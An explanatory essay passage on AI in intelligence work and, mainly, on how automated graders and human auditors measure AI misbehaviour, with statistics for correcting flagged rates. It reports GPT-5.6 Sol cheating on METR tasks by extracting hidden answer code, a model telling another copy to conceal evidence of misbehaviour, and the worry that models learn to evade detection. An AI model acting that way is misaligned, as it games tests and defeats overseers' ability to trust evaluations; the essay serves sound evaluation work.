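The CIA's use of AI has expanded quickly. The Aspen Institute (2024) described OSIRIS, a CIA platform that summarises public information and answers questions through a chatbot, and stressed that it did not produce analytic reports. In April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that it had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), no human took part in writing it. This does not settle whether a human reviewed the report before anyone relied on it.

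Ellis also expects AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, but said they would not do the analysts' thinking for them. The Cipher Brief reports that some AI-generated products elsewhere already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. It mentions this in a discussion of satellite and drone imagery, where AI is used mostly for detection.

The American rules mostly date from the winter of 2024–25. In December 2024 ODNI issued a standard for citing public and commercial information in intelligence reports, which covers services that use AI, as Federal News Network reported. ICD 505, issued in January 2025, makes staff accountable for analysis they derive from AI and requires that they be able to challenge, reject or replace the AI's findings. This resembles letting the analyst alter the forecast. The directive's policy section does not require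 staff to show readers the finding they replaced.

In June 2026 the White House told military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* (2026). Suitor, whose company sells AI systems for intelligence work, wants each report to include a record of what the AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected. He has an interest in recommending features his company could supply, but such a record would let readers see any AI finding that the analyst replaced.

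Britain has published less. Its guidance on uncertainty appeared in March 2025, eleven months after Hughes and colleagues called for standard wording about the limits of AI, but it does not mention AI. Britain seems to have published no guidance on such wording since, though the agencies may have classified rules. A British analyst can look up the official term for a 70% probability, but no public rule covers whether to disclose that a machine produced the forecast.

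## How automated graders err, and how to correct their results

An automated grader flagged 30 of the evaluator's 1,000 transcripts for misbehaviour. Unlike a forecast, this result will never be checked against a later outcome, so she can't tell what the 3% means until she knows how the grader errs.

### Scripts, rubrics and auditing agents

A test script is a program that runs an AI system's output and checks the result against what the task's author expected. SWE-bench Verified uses such scripts to grade 500 programming problems, each taken from a real bug report in an open-source project. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The script then runs one set of tests that fail as long as the bug is there, and another that checks whether the rest of the program still works. The change has to pass all the tests, which the model can't see.

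A script can't tell whether a reply was honest, so developers often use a language model to grade qualities like honesty. They give it the transcript and a rubric, which is a written description of what to look for and how to score it. The grader returns a score, for example from 1 to 10, usually with a short justification. To get a rate, the developers choose a threshold and calculate the share of transcripts that reach it. In another common design, the grader compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one.

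Auditing agents also create the situations they grade. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that uses three language models: an auditor, the model under test and a judge. The auditor receives an instruction, such as to find out whether the tested model flatters its users. It invents a scenario and simulates everything the tested model deals with, including the user and any software tools. The judge then reads the conversation and scores the extent of the behaviour.

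*AuditBench* (2026) ran Petri's 106 standard scenarios three times on each tested model, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The 50 transcripts that the judge rated most worrying or bizarre then went to another AI agent for investigation. That agent could read the judge's summaries and the full conversations for those 50, but it never saw the other 268 or so. If the judge gave a serious case a low score, the investigation missed it too.

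Petri began as a tool for exploration. Anthropic's Bloom, released in December 2025, estimates how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Given a description of the behaviour, it defines what counts as an instance, generates scenarios, runs them and scores the results.

A rate measured by an automated auditor describes how the tested model behaves in that auditor's scenarios, and it may be far from the rate in ordinary use. *Audit tools of the trade* found that the behavior an automated auditor elicits can depend on the context the auditor receives. If an evaluator gives the auditor extra background for one model but not for another, the two rates therefore aren't comparable.

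### Tests that reject correct answers

Scripts apply the same rule every time, even when the rule is wrong. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tests from an older benchmark, and three experts reviewed each problem. In February 2026 the company re-examined 138 of the 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

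The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the audited problems. In one, they import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests cover three. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

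The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model kept failing them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. If no honest solution can pass those, the highest honest score is about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining failures may have been due to faulty tests. The audit was also a poor way to find tests that accept wrong solutions, since problems with such tests would rarely have been among the 138.

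Faulty tests can reward a model for having seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter that the description does not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but NeuronFeed reported that a later audit found flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

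FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had errors on a similar scale. A model submits its answer as a short program, and if the official answer is wrong, a correct submission scores zero. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the 350 problems, and in June 2026 it corrected 135 and removed 12 more, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. An early human review had estimated the share at about 5%, and an AI-assisted audit found the other errors, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

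Scores rose after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. This makes sense if a wrong official answer lowers every strong model's score by about the same amount. Someone using the old scores to choose between two models would mostly have chosen correctly, but would have underestimated how much mathematics AI could do. Rankings on SWE-bench Verified are less safe to rely on, because models may differ in how many of its solutions they have memorised.

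Mathematicians can avoid wrong official answers by asking for a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch AI does this for a newer set of 68 problems. The check is reliable only if the formal statement matches the intended problem. Epoch had AI write 18 of the 68 statements and warns that some may contain errors.

### When nobody agrees what counts as success

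Even when the tests work as intended, the result can remain uncertain. METR, a non-profit, tests AI models on over 100 software tasks to estimate each model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon using three different ways of scoring cheating attempts.

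| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Its usual rule is a sensible way to estimate how much work the model will do within the rules, but it may underestimate what the model is capable of, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving the attempts out isn't neutral, because it removed all of METR's data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

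More human labels would not show which rule is right. An evaluator can only choose a rule before the test, publish the results under the alternative rules as well, and explain which question each one answers. METR instead used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

All three figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, because undetected cheating counts as a success under every rule. Researchers increasingly use language models to search for cheating. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes one benchmark whose judge model read the agents' code and found 23 signs of misused test data. It also describes Docent, a transcript-analysis tool that helped its developers find unsolvable benchmark problems. These searches can catch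 errors that a script would miss, but they replace a fixed rule with a grader that has its own biases.

### Biases of language models as graders

When a language model compares two answers, their order can decide the winner. Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) by showing models the same pairs in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on only 65% of the pairs, and its inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured whichever answer came first. Current models may do better, but an evaluator can easily check for this bias by running every comparison in both orders, and can correct for it by counting a win only when the verdicts agree.

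Graders also tend to prefer longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues told one model to be either concise or verbose. Its win rate against a fixed opponent was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when verbose. They reduced this bias by statistically estimating what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length.

Reversing the order of the answers doesn't help if a grader favours answers from its own model family. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet systematically scored their own answers, and those of related models, higher than human ratings of quality justified. The comparison with human ratings is essential because a good model that ranks its own answers first may be right.

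A grader can also make the same mistakes as the model it grades. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has three wrong options, unrelated mistakes would match only a third of the time. A grader that shares a misconception with the tested model will mark the mistake as correct, probably with confidence. More graders help only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

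Small changes in a rubric can also affect results. "The model hid relevant information from the user" requires the grader to judge intent, while "the model did not mention relevant information" also covers forgetfulness. An evaluator who switches from the first wording to the second might see the flagged rate double even though the tested model's behaviour has not changed. METR believes that the wording of task instructions can affect the behaviour itself, by changing how often a model cheats.

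Automated graders sometimes refuse to grade a transcript. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used two language models to rate the auditor's behavior in 893 Petri transcripts. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them, mostly about cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. The researchers averaged the two ratings when they had both and otherwise used the single rating available. If Opus 5 is the stricter of the two, its missing ratings will make transcripts about weapons look better than the others.

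### Anthropic's automation index

The automation index that Anthropic published in September 2026 has several of these problems. It estimates how much of the company's AI research its Claude models do, using Epoch AI's six-level scale, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. At AL3, the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction.

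Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other work records. A bias toward Claude models could lead them to credit Claude with work that people directed, and the records may omit much of what researchers decided but didn't write down. The index's trend is nevertheless harder to dismiss than its level. If the raters had often mistaken other work for AL4, they would have rated more than 1% of the work as AL4 in February, so the same false-alarm rate can't explain most of the rise to 26%.

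But the rate may have changed. By August, over 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so the raters probably had to judge many more cases near the boundary between the two, where mistakes are most likely. A fair test would have outsiders label a random sample of tasks without seeing the models' ratings. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, according to Anthropic, other laboratories could produce the index with third-party validation.

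Surveying Anthropic's staff would not be an easy substitute. In May, METR reviewed a risk report in which the company had relied on a survey of how its employees used a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and their framing. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

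### Comparing the grader with people

To validate her grader, the evaluator needs reference labels from people who apply the same rubric without seeing the grader's verdicts, which might sway them (the automation bias described earlier). At least two people should label some of the same transcripts so that she can compare the grader's agreement with them to their agreement with each other. A grader can't be expected to agree with one expert much more often than another expert does. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons without ties, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

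When misbehaviour is rare, simple agreement is too generous. If 9.3% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, a grader that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human label 90.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a grader flags 80% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the harmless transcripts (its specificity). If 9.3% of transcripts are real cases, the grader flags 12% of all transcripts and agrees with the correct labels on 93.6%. Two raters who flagged 12% and 9.3% at random would agree on 80.9%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.936 − 0.809) / (1 − 0.809), or 0.66. If two people each flag 9.3% and agree on 95%, their kappa is 0.70, so the grader does nearly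 as well as a second person.

A grader's kappa depends on how common the behaviour is. The same grader would have a kappa of 0.75 if half the transcripts contained misbehaviour, and 0.22 if 1% did. An evaluator who reports only kappa therefore makes it hard to compare her grader with one from another test. Sensitivity and specificity are easier to compare across tests, and she also needs them to correct the measured rate of misbehaviour.

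A judge whose scores correlate well with human scores can still produce an inaccurate rate. In its announcement of Bloom, Anthropic reported a rank correlation of 0.86 between the best judge model's scores and human scores on 40 transcripts. That means the judge put the transcripts in roughly the right order. It could still have scored all of them two points too high, and the share that reached a threshold of 7 out of 10 would then be too large.

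How a reviewer chooses transcripts to label affects the grader's measured sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags. Suppose the grader flags 120 of 1,000 transcripts. The reviewer reads all 120 and finds 75 real cases, then reads 88 of the other 880 and finds 2 more. A simple count gives a sensitivity of 75 out of 77, or 97%. But she read only a tenth of the unflagged transcripts, so the 2 cases represent about 20, and the sensitivity is about 75 out of 95, or 79%. Even that estimate is rough. Finding 2 cases in 88 is compatible with anything from about 2 to 70 missed cases in the 880, so the sensitivity could be as low as 52%.

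### From the flagged rate to the true rate

With these two numbers, she can correct the flagged rate. Call the true rate *θ*. The grader flags a share of the real cases and, by mistake, a share of the harmless transcripts:

flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for *θ* gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language models:

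true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader flags 12% of 1,000 transcripts from a new test, and it has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected estimate of the true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%.

| | Real misbehaviour | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 | 45 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 19 | 861 | 880 |
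| Total | 93 | 907 | 1,000 |

About 62% of the 120 flags are right (counts are rounded). The false alarms outnumber the missed cases, so the raw 12% is too high. If misbehaviour were common enough, the raw rate would be too low. At a true rate of 50%, for example, this grader would flag only 42.5%.

If the grader flags 5% of transcripts, the formula gives zero, because a grader with a specificity of 0.95 flags 5% of harmless transcripts and false alarms alone could account for every flag. For the evaluator's original 3%, the formula gives −2.7%, which is impossible. A negative estimate usually means the specificity was wrong, either because she labelled too few transcripts or because the grader raises fewer false alarms on these tasks than on those she labelled. She can't use this grader to measure a rate of around 3% unless she knows its specificity much more precisely. With only 30 flags,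 it is simpler to read them all, which removes the false alarms and leaves only the missed cases to estimate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers routinely report an LLM judge's raw scores as estimates of a model's quality, without correcting them or giving a confidence interval.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

A corrected rate carries the uncertainty of the sensitivity and the specificity as well as that of the flagged rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes all three. Its main part is the variance

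[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / (sens + spec − 1)²

where *p* is the flagged rate among *n* transcripts, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the numbers of harmless and real cases with human labels.

Suppose the evaluator estimated the grader's sensitivity from 40 real cases, of which it caught 32, and its specificity from 160 harmless ones, of which it did not flag 152. The 95% interval around her 9.3% estimate then runs from about 4% to 14.5%. About two-thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity. If she graded 100,000 transcripts instead of 1,000, the interval would shrink by only about a seventh, so her time is better spent labelling more harmless transcripts. When the grader flags 5%, the estimate is zero, but the interval still reaches about 4%, so she shouldn't report that the model never misbehaves.

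The denominator makes corrected results much less precise when the grader is weak. It is 0.75² for this grader but 0.30² for one with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.60, so the same sampling errors have two and a half times the effect on the corrected estimate. A grader whose sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 flags real and harmless cases at the same rate, so its results cannot be corrected.

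Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations where the grader had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended. The usual interval around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of error cancelled. They also give an example in which about 200 human labels narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points. This example is favourable because the corrected rate is zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off.

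The labels alone can also give a more precise estimate than using them to correct the grader's rate. If the evaluator labels 200 randomly chosen transcripts and counts the real cases, she gets a margin of about 4 points around 9.3%. If she uses the same labels to correct the grader's rate, the margin is 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues also found that the labels alone were more precise for all seven language models they tried as graders on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between answers. Even in the most favourable case, with a true rate of 50%, the corrected rate is more precise only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both above about 0.85. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to improve precision on an easier benchmark.

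### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the labels when they come from the same test. It starts from the rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it for luck in which transcripts went into the sample:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (flagged rate in the whole test − flagged rate in sample)

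If the grader flags 12% of the whole test but 15% of the labelled sample, the sample probably contains too many real cases, so the formula lowers the estimate. The basic version sets λ to 1. A later version uses whichever λ gives the smallest variance, and for this grader that λ is about 0.5. The table shows the margins for 200 random labels and 1,000 other transcripts.

| Method | 95% margin around 9.3% |
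|---|---|
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±5.2 points |
| Human labels alone (λ = 0) | ±4.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±4.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.5 | ±3.2 points |

With λ = 1, she gains nothing over using the human labels alone, because the grader's mistakes add about as much noise as its verdicts remove. With λ = 0.5, the grader is worth roughly 120 extra human labels, which is useful but probably fewer than someone would expect from automatically grading 1,000 transcripts.

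### Why validation may not carry over to the next model

One advantage of correcting by sensitivity and specificity is that the labels can come from a different test. Suppose the evaluator keeps her old labels and the next model misbehaves in 40% of its transcripts. The same grader flags 35%, and the formula gives (0.35 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 40%. Prediction-powered inference in its basic form would subtract the old 2.7-point difference between flags and human labels and give 32%. Lee and colleagues show in general that their correction stays unbiased when the true rate changes, as long as the grader's error rates don't.

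The old correction can fail on a new model because the grader's sensitivity depends on what the misbehaviour looks like, and a new model may misbehave in subtler ways. Suppose the sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.40 while the true rate of misbehaviour rises to 20% and the false-positive rate stays at 0.05. The grader then flags 0.40 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 12% of the transcripts, the same share as before. An evaluator who applies the old correction will again report 9.3%, although the true rate has more than doubled.

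METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol discusses OpenAI incidents in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it fairly reassuring that these tendencies were so easy to see. It wrote that it might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer of them, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Developers increase this risk when they train a model to score well with the same grader that will later test it.

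So the evaluator needs some new labels for each new model, and they should include transcripts that the grader did not flag, because a fall in sensitivity shows up only there. She should also relabel after changing the rubric or the model behind the grader. If she can label only a few dozen transcripts, she won't get a precise estimate of the new sensitivity, but she may detect a large drop. In the example above, one in seven unflagged transcripts would contain misbehaviour, rather than the one in 47 she would have expected. A sample of fifty unflagged transcripts would then contain about seven real cases instead of one.

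### When the human labels are wrong

Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, but careful people can be very wrong, as FrontierMath's early review and SWE-bench Verified's use of three experts per problem show. Expert mathematicians also had trouble when they spent two days at Harvard grading AI proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, but some proofs were so close to that line that the final scores were partly a toss-up, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

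Wrong labels distort a grader's measured performance most when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain real cases, and the person labelling them catches 9 but also mislabels 2% of the harmless ones, or about 20. The labels then show 29 cases. A perfect grader would flag only 9 of these, so its sensitivity would appear to be 31%. But if a tested model writes a convincing false excuse and both the person and the grader believe it, their agreement makes the grader look better than it is.

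Having two people label each transcript independently would remove most random slips. If each mislabels 2% of the harmless transcripts, both will make the same mistake on only 0.04% of them, and a third person can settle the disagreements. A second labeller doesn't help when a vague rubric leads both people to the same mistake. When labellers keep disagreeing about the same kind of transcript, the evaluator should rewrite the rubric and have them label again.

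Rechecking only the transcripts where the grader and the labels disagree can only raise the grader's measured accuracy, because every label that changes moves towards the grader's verdict. The evaluator should also have people recheck a random sample of the transcripts where the grader and the labels agree, and keep the original labels so that others can see how many changed.

For some behaviours, researchers can create test cases with known answers. They can train a model to have a hidden habit, as in the models *AuditBench* uses, and count how often a grader finds it. This measures the grader's sensitivity without relying on anyone's reading of a transcript, though a planted habit may be easier or harder to spot than one that arises by accident.

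Competent people will still disagree about some transcripts because the behaviour itself is borderline. Taking a majority vote among three people hides the disagreement, and a fourth person might reverse the result. The evaluator can calculate the misbehaviour rate twice, counting the disputed transcripts once as misbehaviour and once as harmless. If the two rates are 7% and 12%, and the developer has promised not to release a model above 10%, whoever decides about the release needs to see both.

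## How auditors decide what to check themselves

An outside auditor usually arrives after the automated grader has finished. Suppose she receives 10,000 transcripts, 300 of which the grader has flagged for misbehaviour, and has time to read 400. She doesn't know yet that 200 of the flags are right and 100 are false alarms, or that the grader missed 97 real cases among the 9,700 transcripts it didn't flag. How much of this she finds out depends on which 400 she reads.

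| Transcripts she reads | What they can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | The share of flags that are false alarms | Every missed case |
| Unflagged, at random | Roughly how many cases the grader missed | False alarms, and very rare misses |
| Low grader confidence | Where the grader struggles | Confident mistakes |
| Two graders disagree | That at least one grader is wrong | Mistakes that both make |
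| Most consequential | Whether the verdicts that matter most are right | The error rate everywhere else |

### Flags and misses

If the auditor reads all 300 flags, she learns that a third of them are false alarms. But she can't tell whether the grader missed no cases or 2,000, because any missed cases are in transcripts she hasn't opened.

To estimate the misses, she has to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. Lawyers call this elusion testing and use it to check whether a search of electronic records overlooked relevant documents. The law firm Sidley describes a US patent case over a neck fan in which the parties disputed whether the plaintiff had handed over all its relevant emails. Both sides agreed to an order that required the plaintiff to redo part of its search and review a random sample of the documents it had left out.

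Auditors who sample only the unflagged pile can overestimate how much a search found, because they haven't checked whether the flagged items are right. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* explains this problem in legal reviews. If the auditor assumed that all 300 flags were right, she would conclude that the grader had caught 300 of 397 real cases, or 76%. Only 200 of the flags were right, so the grader caught 200 of 297, or 67%.

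In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long data-analysis tasks, three people checked 450 machine-graded answers, half passes and half failures, without seeing the grades. They rejected 22 of the 225 passes and accepted 9 of the 225 failures, so checking only the failures would have missed most of the grader's mistakes. They agreed with the grader on 93% of the sample, but the grader's accuracy on the whole benchmark depends on what share of answers passed. At these error rates, it would be about 95% if nine in ten answers failed and 91% if nine in ten passed.

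Suppose the auditor reads 100 random flagged transcripts and 300 random unflagged ones. She can estimate the share of correct flags to within about 8 percentage points. She can expect to find about three real cases among the unflagged transcripts, which would be compatible with anything from 20 to 280 misses in total. That range is wide, but splitting the sample this way is better than drawing all 400 at random from the 10,000, which would give her only about 12 flags. Her margin of error for the overall misbehaviour rate is about 1.1 points with the split sample and 1.7 with the fully random one.

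### Looking where the grader is likely to be wrong

Random reading finds few errors per hour, so *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also suggests reading cases where the grader reports low confidence, several graders disagree, or a score only just passed or failed. It recommends checking suspiciously short successes too, since the model may have found a shortcut.

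Grading an exam a second time can reveal a problem without showing which grade is right. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), researchers regraded chat-based exams that a language model had already graded during the conversations. The new grades matched the old ones only about a third of the time. Regrading with the original model gave similar results, so the difference came from the method. During the conversations, the model had updated its grade after every turn, and it seems to have given students too much credit for answers prompted by detailed follow-up questions. Two of the researchers then read ten transcripts themselves and ended up two grades apart on one of them.

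An auditor who checks only disputed and low-confidence cases will miss mistakes that the graders share and make with confidence. Errors are also more common in the cases she checks than elsewhere, so she can't treat the error rate she finds there as the overall rate.

She can avoid this problem by sampling at random within each group and weighting each transcript by the number it represents. Suppose the grader had low confidence in 500 of the unflagged transcripts. She reads 100 of these and finds nine misses, then reads 200 of the other 9,200 and finds one. Each transcript in the first sample represents 5 and each in the second represents 46, so she estimates 9 × 5 + 1 × 46 = 91 misses. About half of that estimate comes from the one miss in the second sample, which is a good reason not to read only low-confidence cases.

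How an auditor divides her time also depends on what the audit is for. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of searching for a coding agent that deleted a database. Such events are rare and easy to recognise, so the search should be broad enough to miss as few as possible, and a person can quickly dismiss the false alarms. But an auditor estimating how a behaviour affects success has to limit both false alarms and missed cases.

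### When a case is worth a person's time

The most consequential cases deserve attention even when the grader is probably right about them. An auditor can make this precise with a rule much like the minister's threshold for buying insurance. She should send a case to a human when

probability of error × chance the human catches it × cost of the error > cost of review

If a review costs €50, a human reviewer catches 70% of errors and an uncorrected error costs €5,000, a review is worth its cost when the chance of an error is above 50 / (0.7 × 5,000), or about 1.4%. That threshold would be 1% if reviewers caught every error. If an uncorrected error costs €500,000, as it might when a model is wrongly cleared of sabotage, the threshold drops to about 0.014%, so nearly every such case is worth reviewing.

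In the example, the grader is wrong about 9% of the low-confidence unflagged transcripts. Reading one costs 50 and prevents an expected loss of 0.09 × 0.7 × 5,000 = 315. For the other unflagged transcripts, the error rate is about 0.5%, so reading one prevents an expected loss of about 18. If the auditor has already read 100 of the low-confidence transcripts, reading the other 400 would cost 20,000 and prevent about 126,000 in expected losses. She could use those figures to ask for more time.

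The rule leaves out the harm reviewers can do. If they also overturn 1% of correct verdicts, at a cost of 2,000 each, the threshold rises from 1.4% to 2%. The rule also counts only the benefit of correcting errors, but reading randomly chosen transcripts also helps auditors estimate the error rates the rule requires. Auditors should therefore reserve some readings for randomly chosen cases below the threshold.

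### What 300 clean readings prove

Suppose the auditor reads 300 random unflagged transcripts and finds no misbehaviour. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, after *n* random checks with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

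A 1% miss rate would still mean 97 missed cases among the 9,700. That is the true number in the example, so she has about a one in twenty chance of getting this reassuring result. To lower the limit to 0.1%, she would need 3,000 readings with no missed cases. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* describes the same difficulty in legal searches, where random samples become more burdensome as relevant documents become rarer.

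The limit also applies only to misbehaviour she would recognise. If she catches 70% of real cases and finds none in 300 readings, the limit on the true rate is 1.4%.

A random sample can easily miss a small group of dangerous cases. If 20 of 9,700 transcripts contain sabotage and an auditor reads 300 at random, there is a 53% chance that she sees none of the 20. If she knows which scenarios give the model an opportunity for sabotage, she should read all the transcripts from those scenarios in addition to the random sample. The sample's results don't apply to a new model or to transcripts that the developer never gave her.

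If she finds one error in the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. She must not discard that sample and keep drawing new ones until one is clean, because one eventually will be by luck.

### Why human checking gets worse

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7% to 30% when psychologists reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes similar increases across many tasks, from about 10% to 30–40%. Misses rise mainly because people start to demand more evidence before they report a target. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices.

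Miss rates at work can be even higher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though these rates also depend on how hard the targets are to see.

Auditors read text instead of searching images, so their miss rates may be quite different. They also rarely learn whether they missed something. In one study that Caruso and colleagues review, people watching for road hazards showed the effect only when they received feedback on their answers. An auditor without feedback might therefore be less affected, but she also couldn't tell if she were.

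An auditor may also have too much to read carefully. Many of the transcripts in the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* contain more than 10,000 words. Reading 400 transcripts of that length, or 4 million words, would take nearly seven working weeks at 250 words a minute. An auditor with two weeks has to skim. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts, which is sensible for getting to know the material but may miss misbehaviour in the middle. If skimming cuts her catch rate from 70% to 30%, the threshold for review rises from 1.4% to 3.3%, and she needs 1,000 clean readings to show that the misbehaviour rate is below 1%.

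### Planted errors, second readers and rotation

Many countries require airport security to plant false threats. Software inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting targets helps people find real ones. Students searched for the letters T and O among similar shapes. With planted targets and feedback, they found 75.6% of the real targets, compared with 68.0% without, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

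In another of their experiments, the planted targets included only one of the two letters, and people got better at finding that letter but not the other. An auditor who plants only obvious lies may therefore get no better at noticing subtle sabotage, so she should ask a colleague to plant several kinds of misbehaviour.

Other evidence on planting test cases is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce misses. Only short periods of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

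Planted cases measure the auditor's catch rate, so they are useful even if they don't improve anyone's reading. If she finds 14 of 20 planted cases, her catch rate is about 70%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 88%. She needs this figure for both the review threshold and the rule of three. She has to remove the planted cases before she estimates the misbehaviour rate.

A second person who reads the same transcript without seeing the first verdict should catch some of what the first reader missed. However, Becker and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether a second searcher reduces the effect of rarity on how often targets are missed. Reading every transcript twice also halves the number a team can cover. If a team has time for 400 readings and each reader catches 70% of cases, reading 200 transcripts twice would find about a third fewer cases than reading 400 once, even if the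 readers' misses were independent.

Double reading is therefore most useful on a small part of the sample, as another way to estimate the catch rate. Suppose one reader finds 14 cases and the other finds 12, with nine in common. The first reader caught nine of the second's 12, which suggests that the first reader's catch rate is 75%. This estimate is too high if both readers overlook the same kinds of cases.

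It is less clear whether rotating reviewers between tasks helps. Becker and colleagues suggest that an agency could use planted targets to see when someone's performance drops and they need a break, but they didn't test breaks or rotation. A manager could easily try it by comparing how many planted cases reviewers find early and late in a shift.

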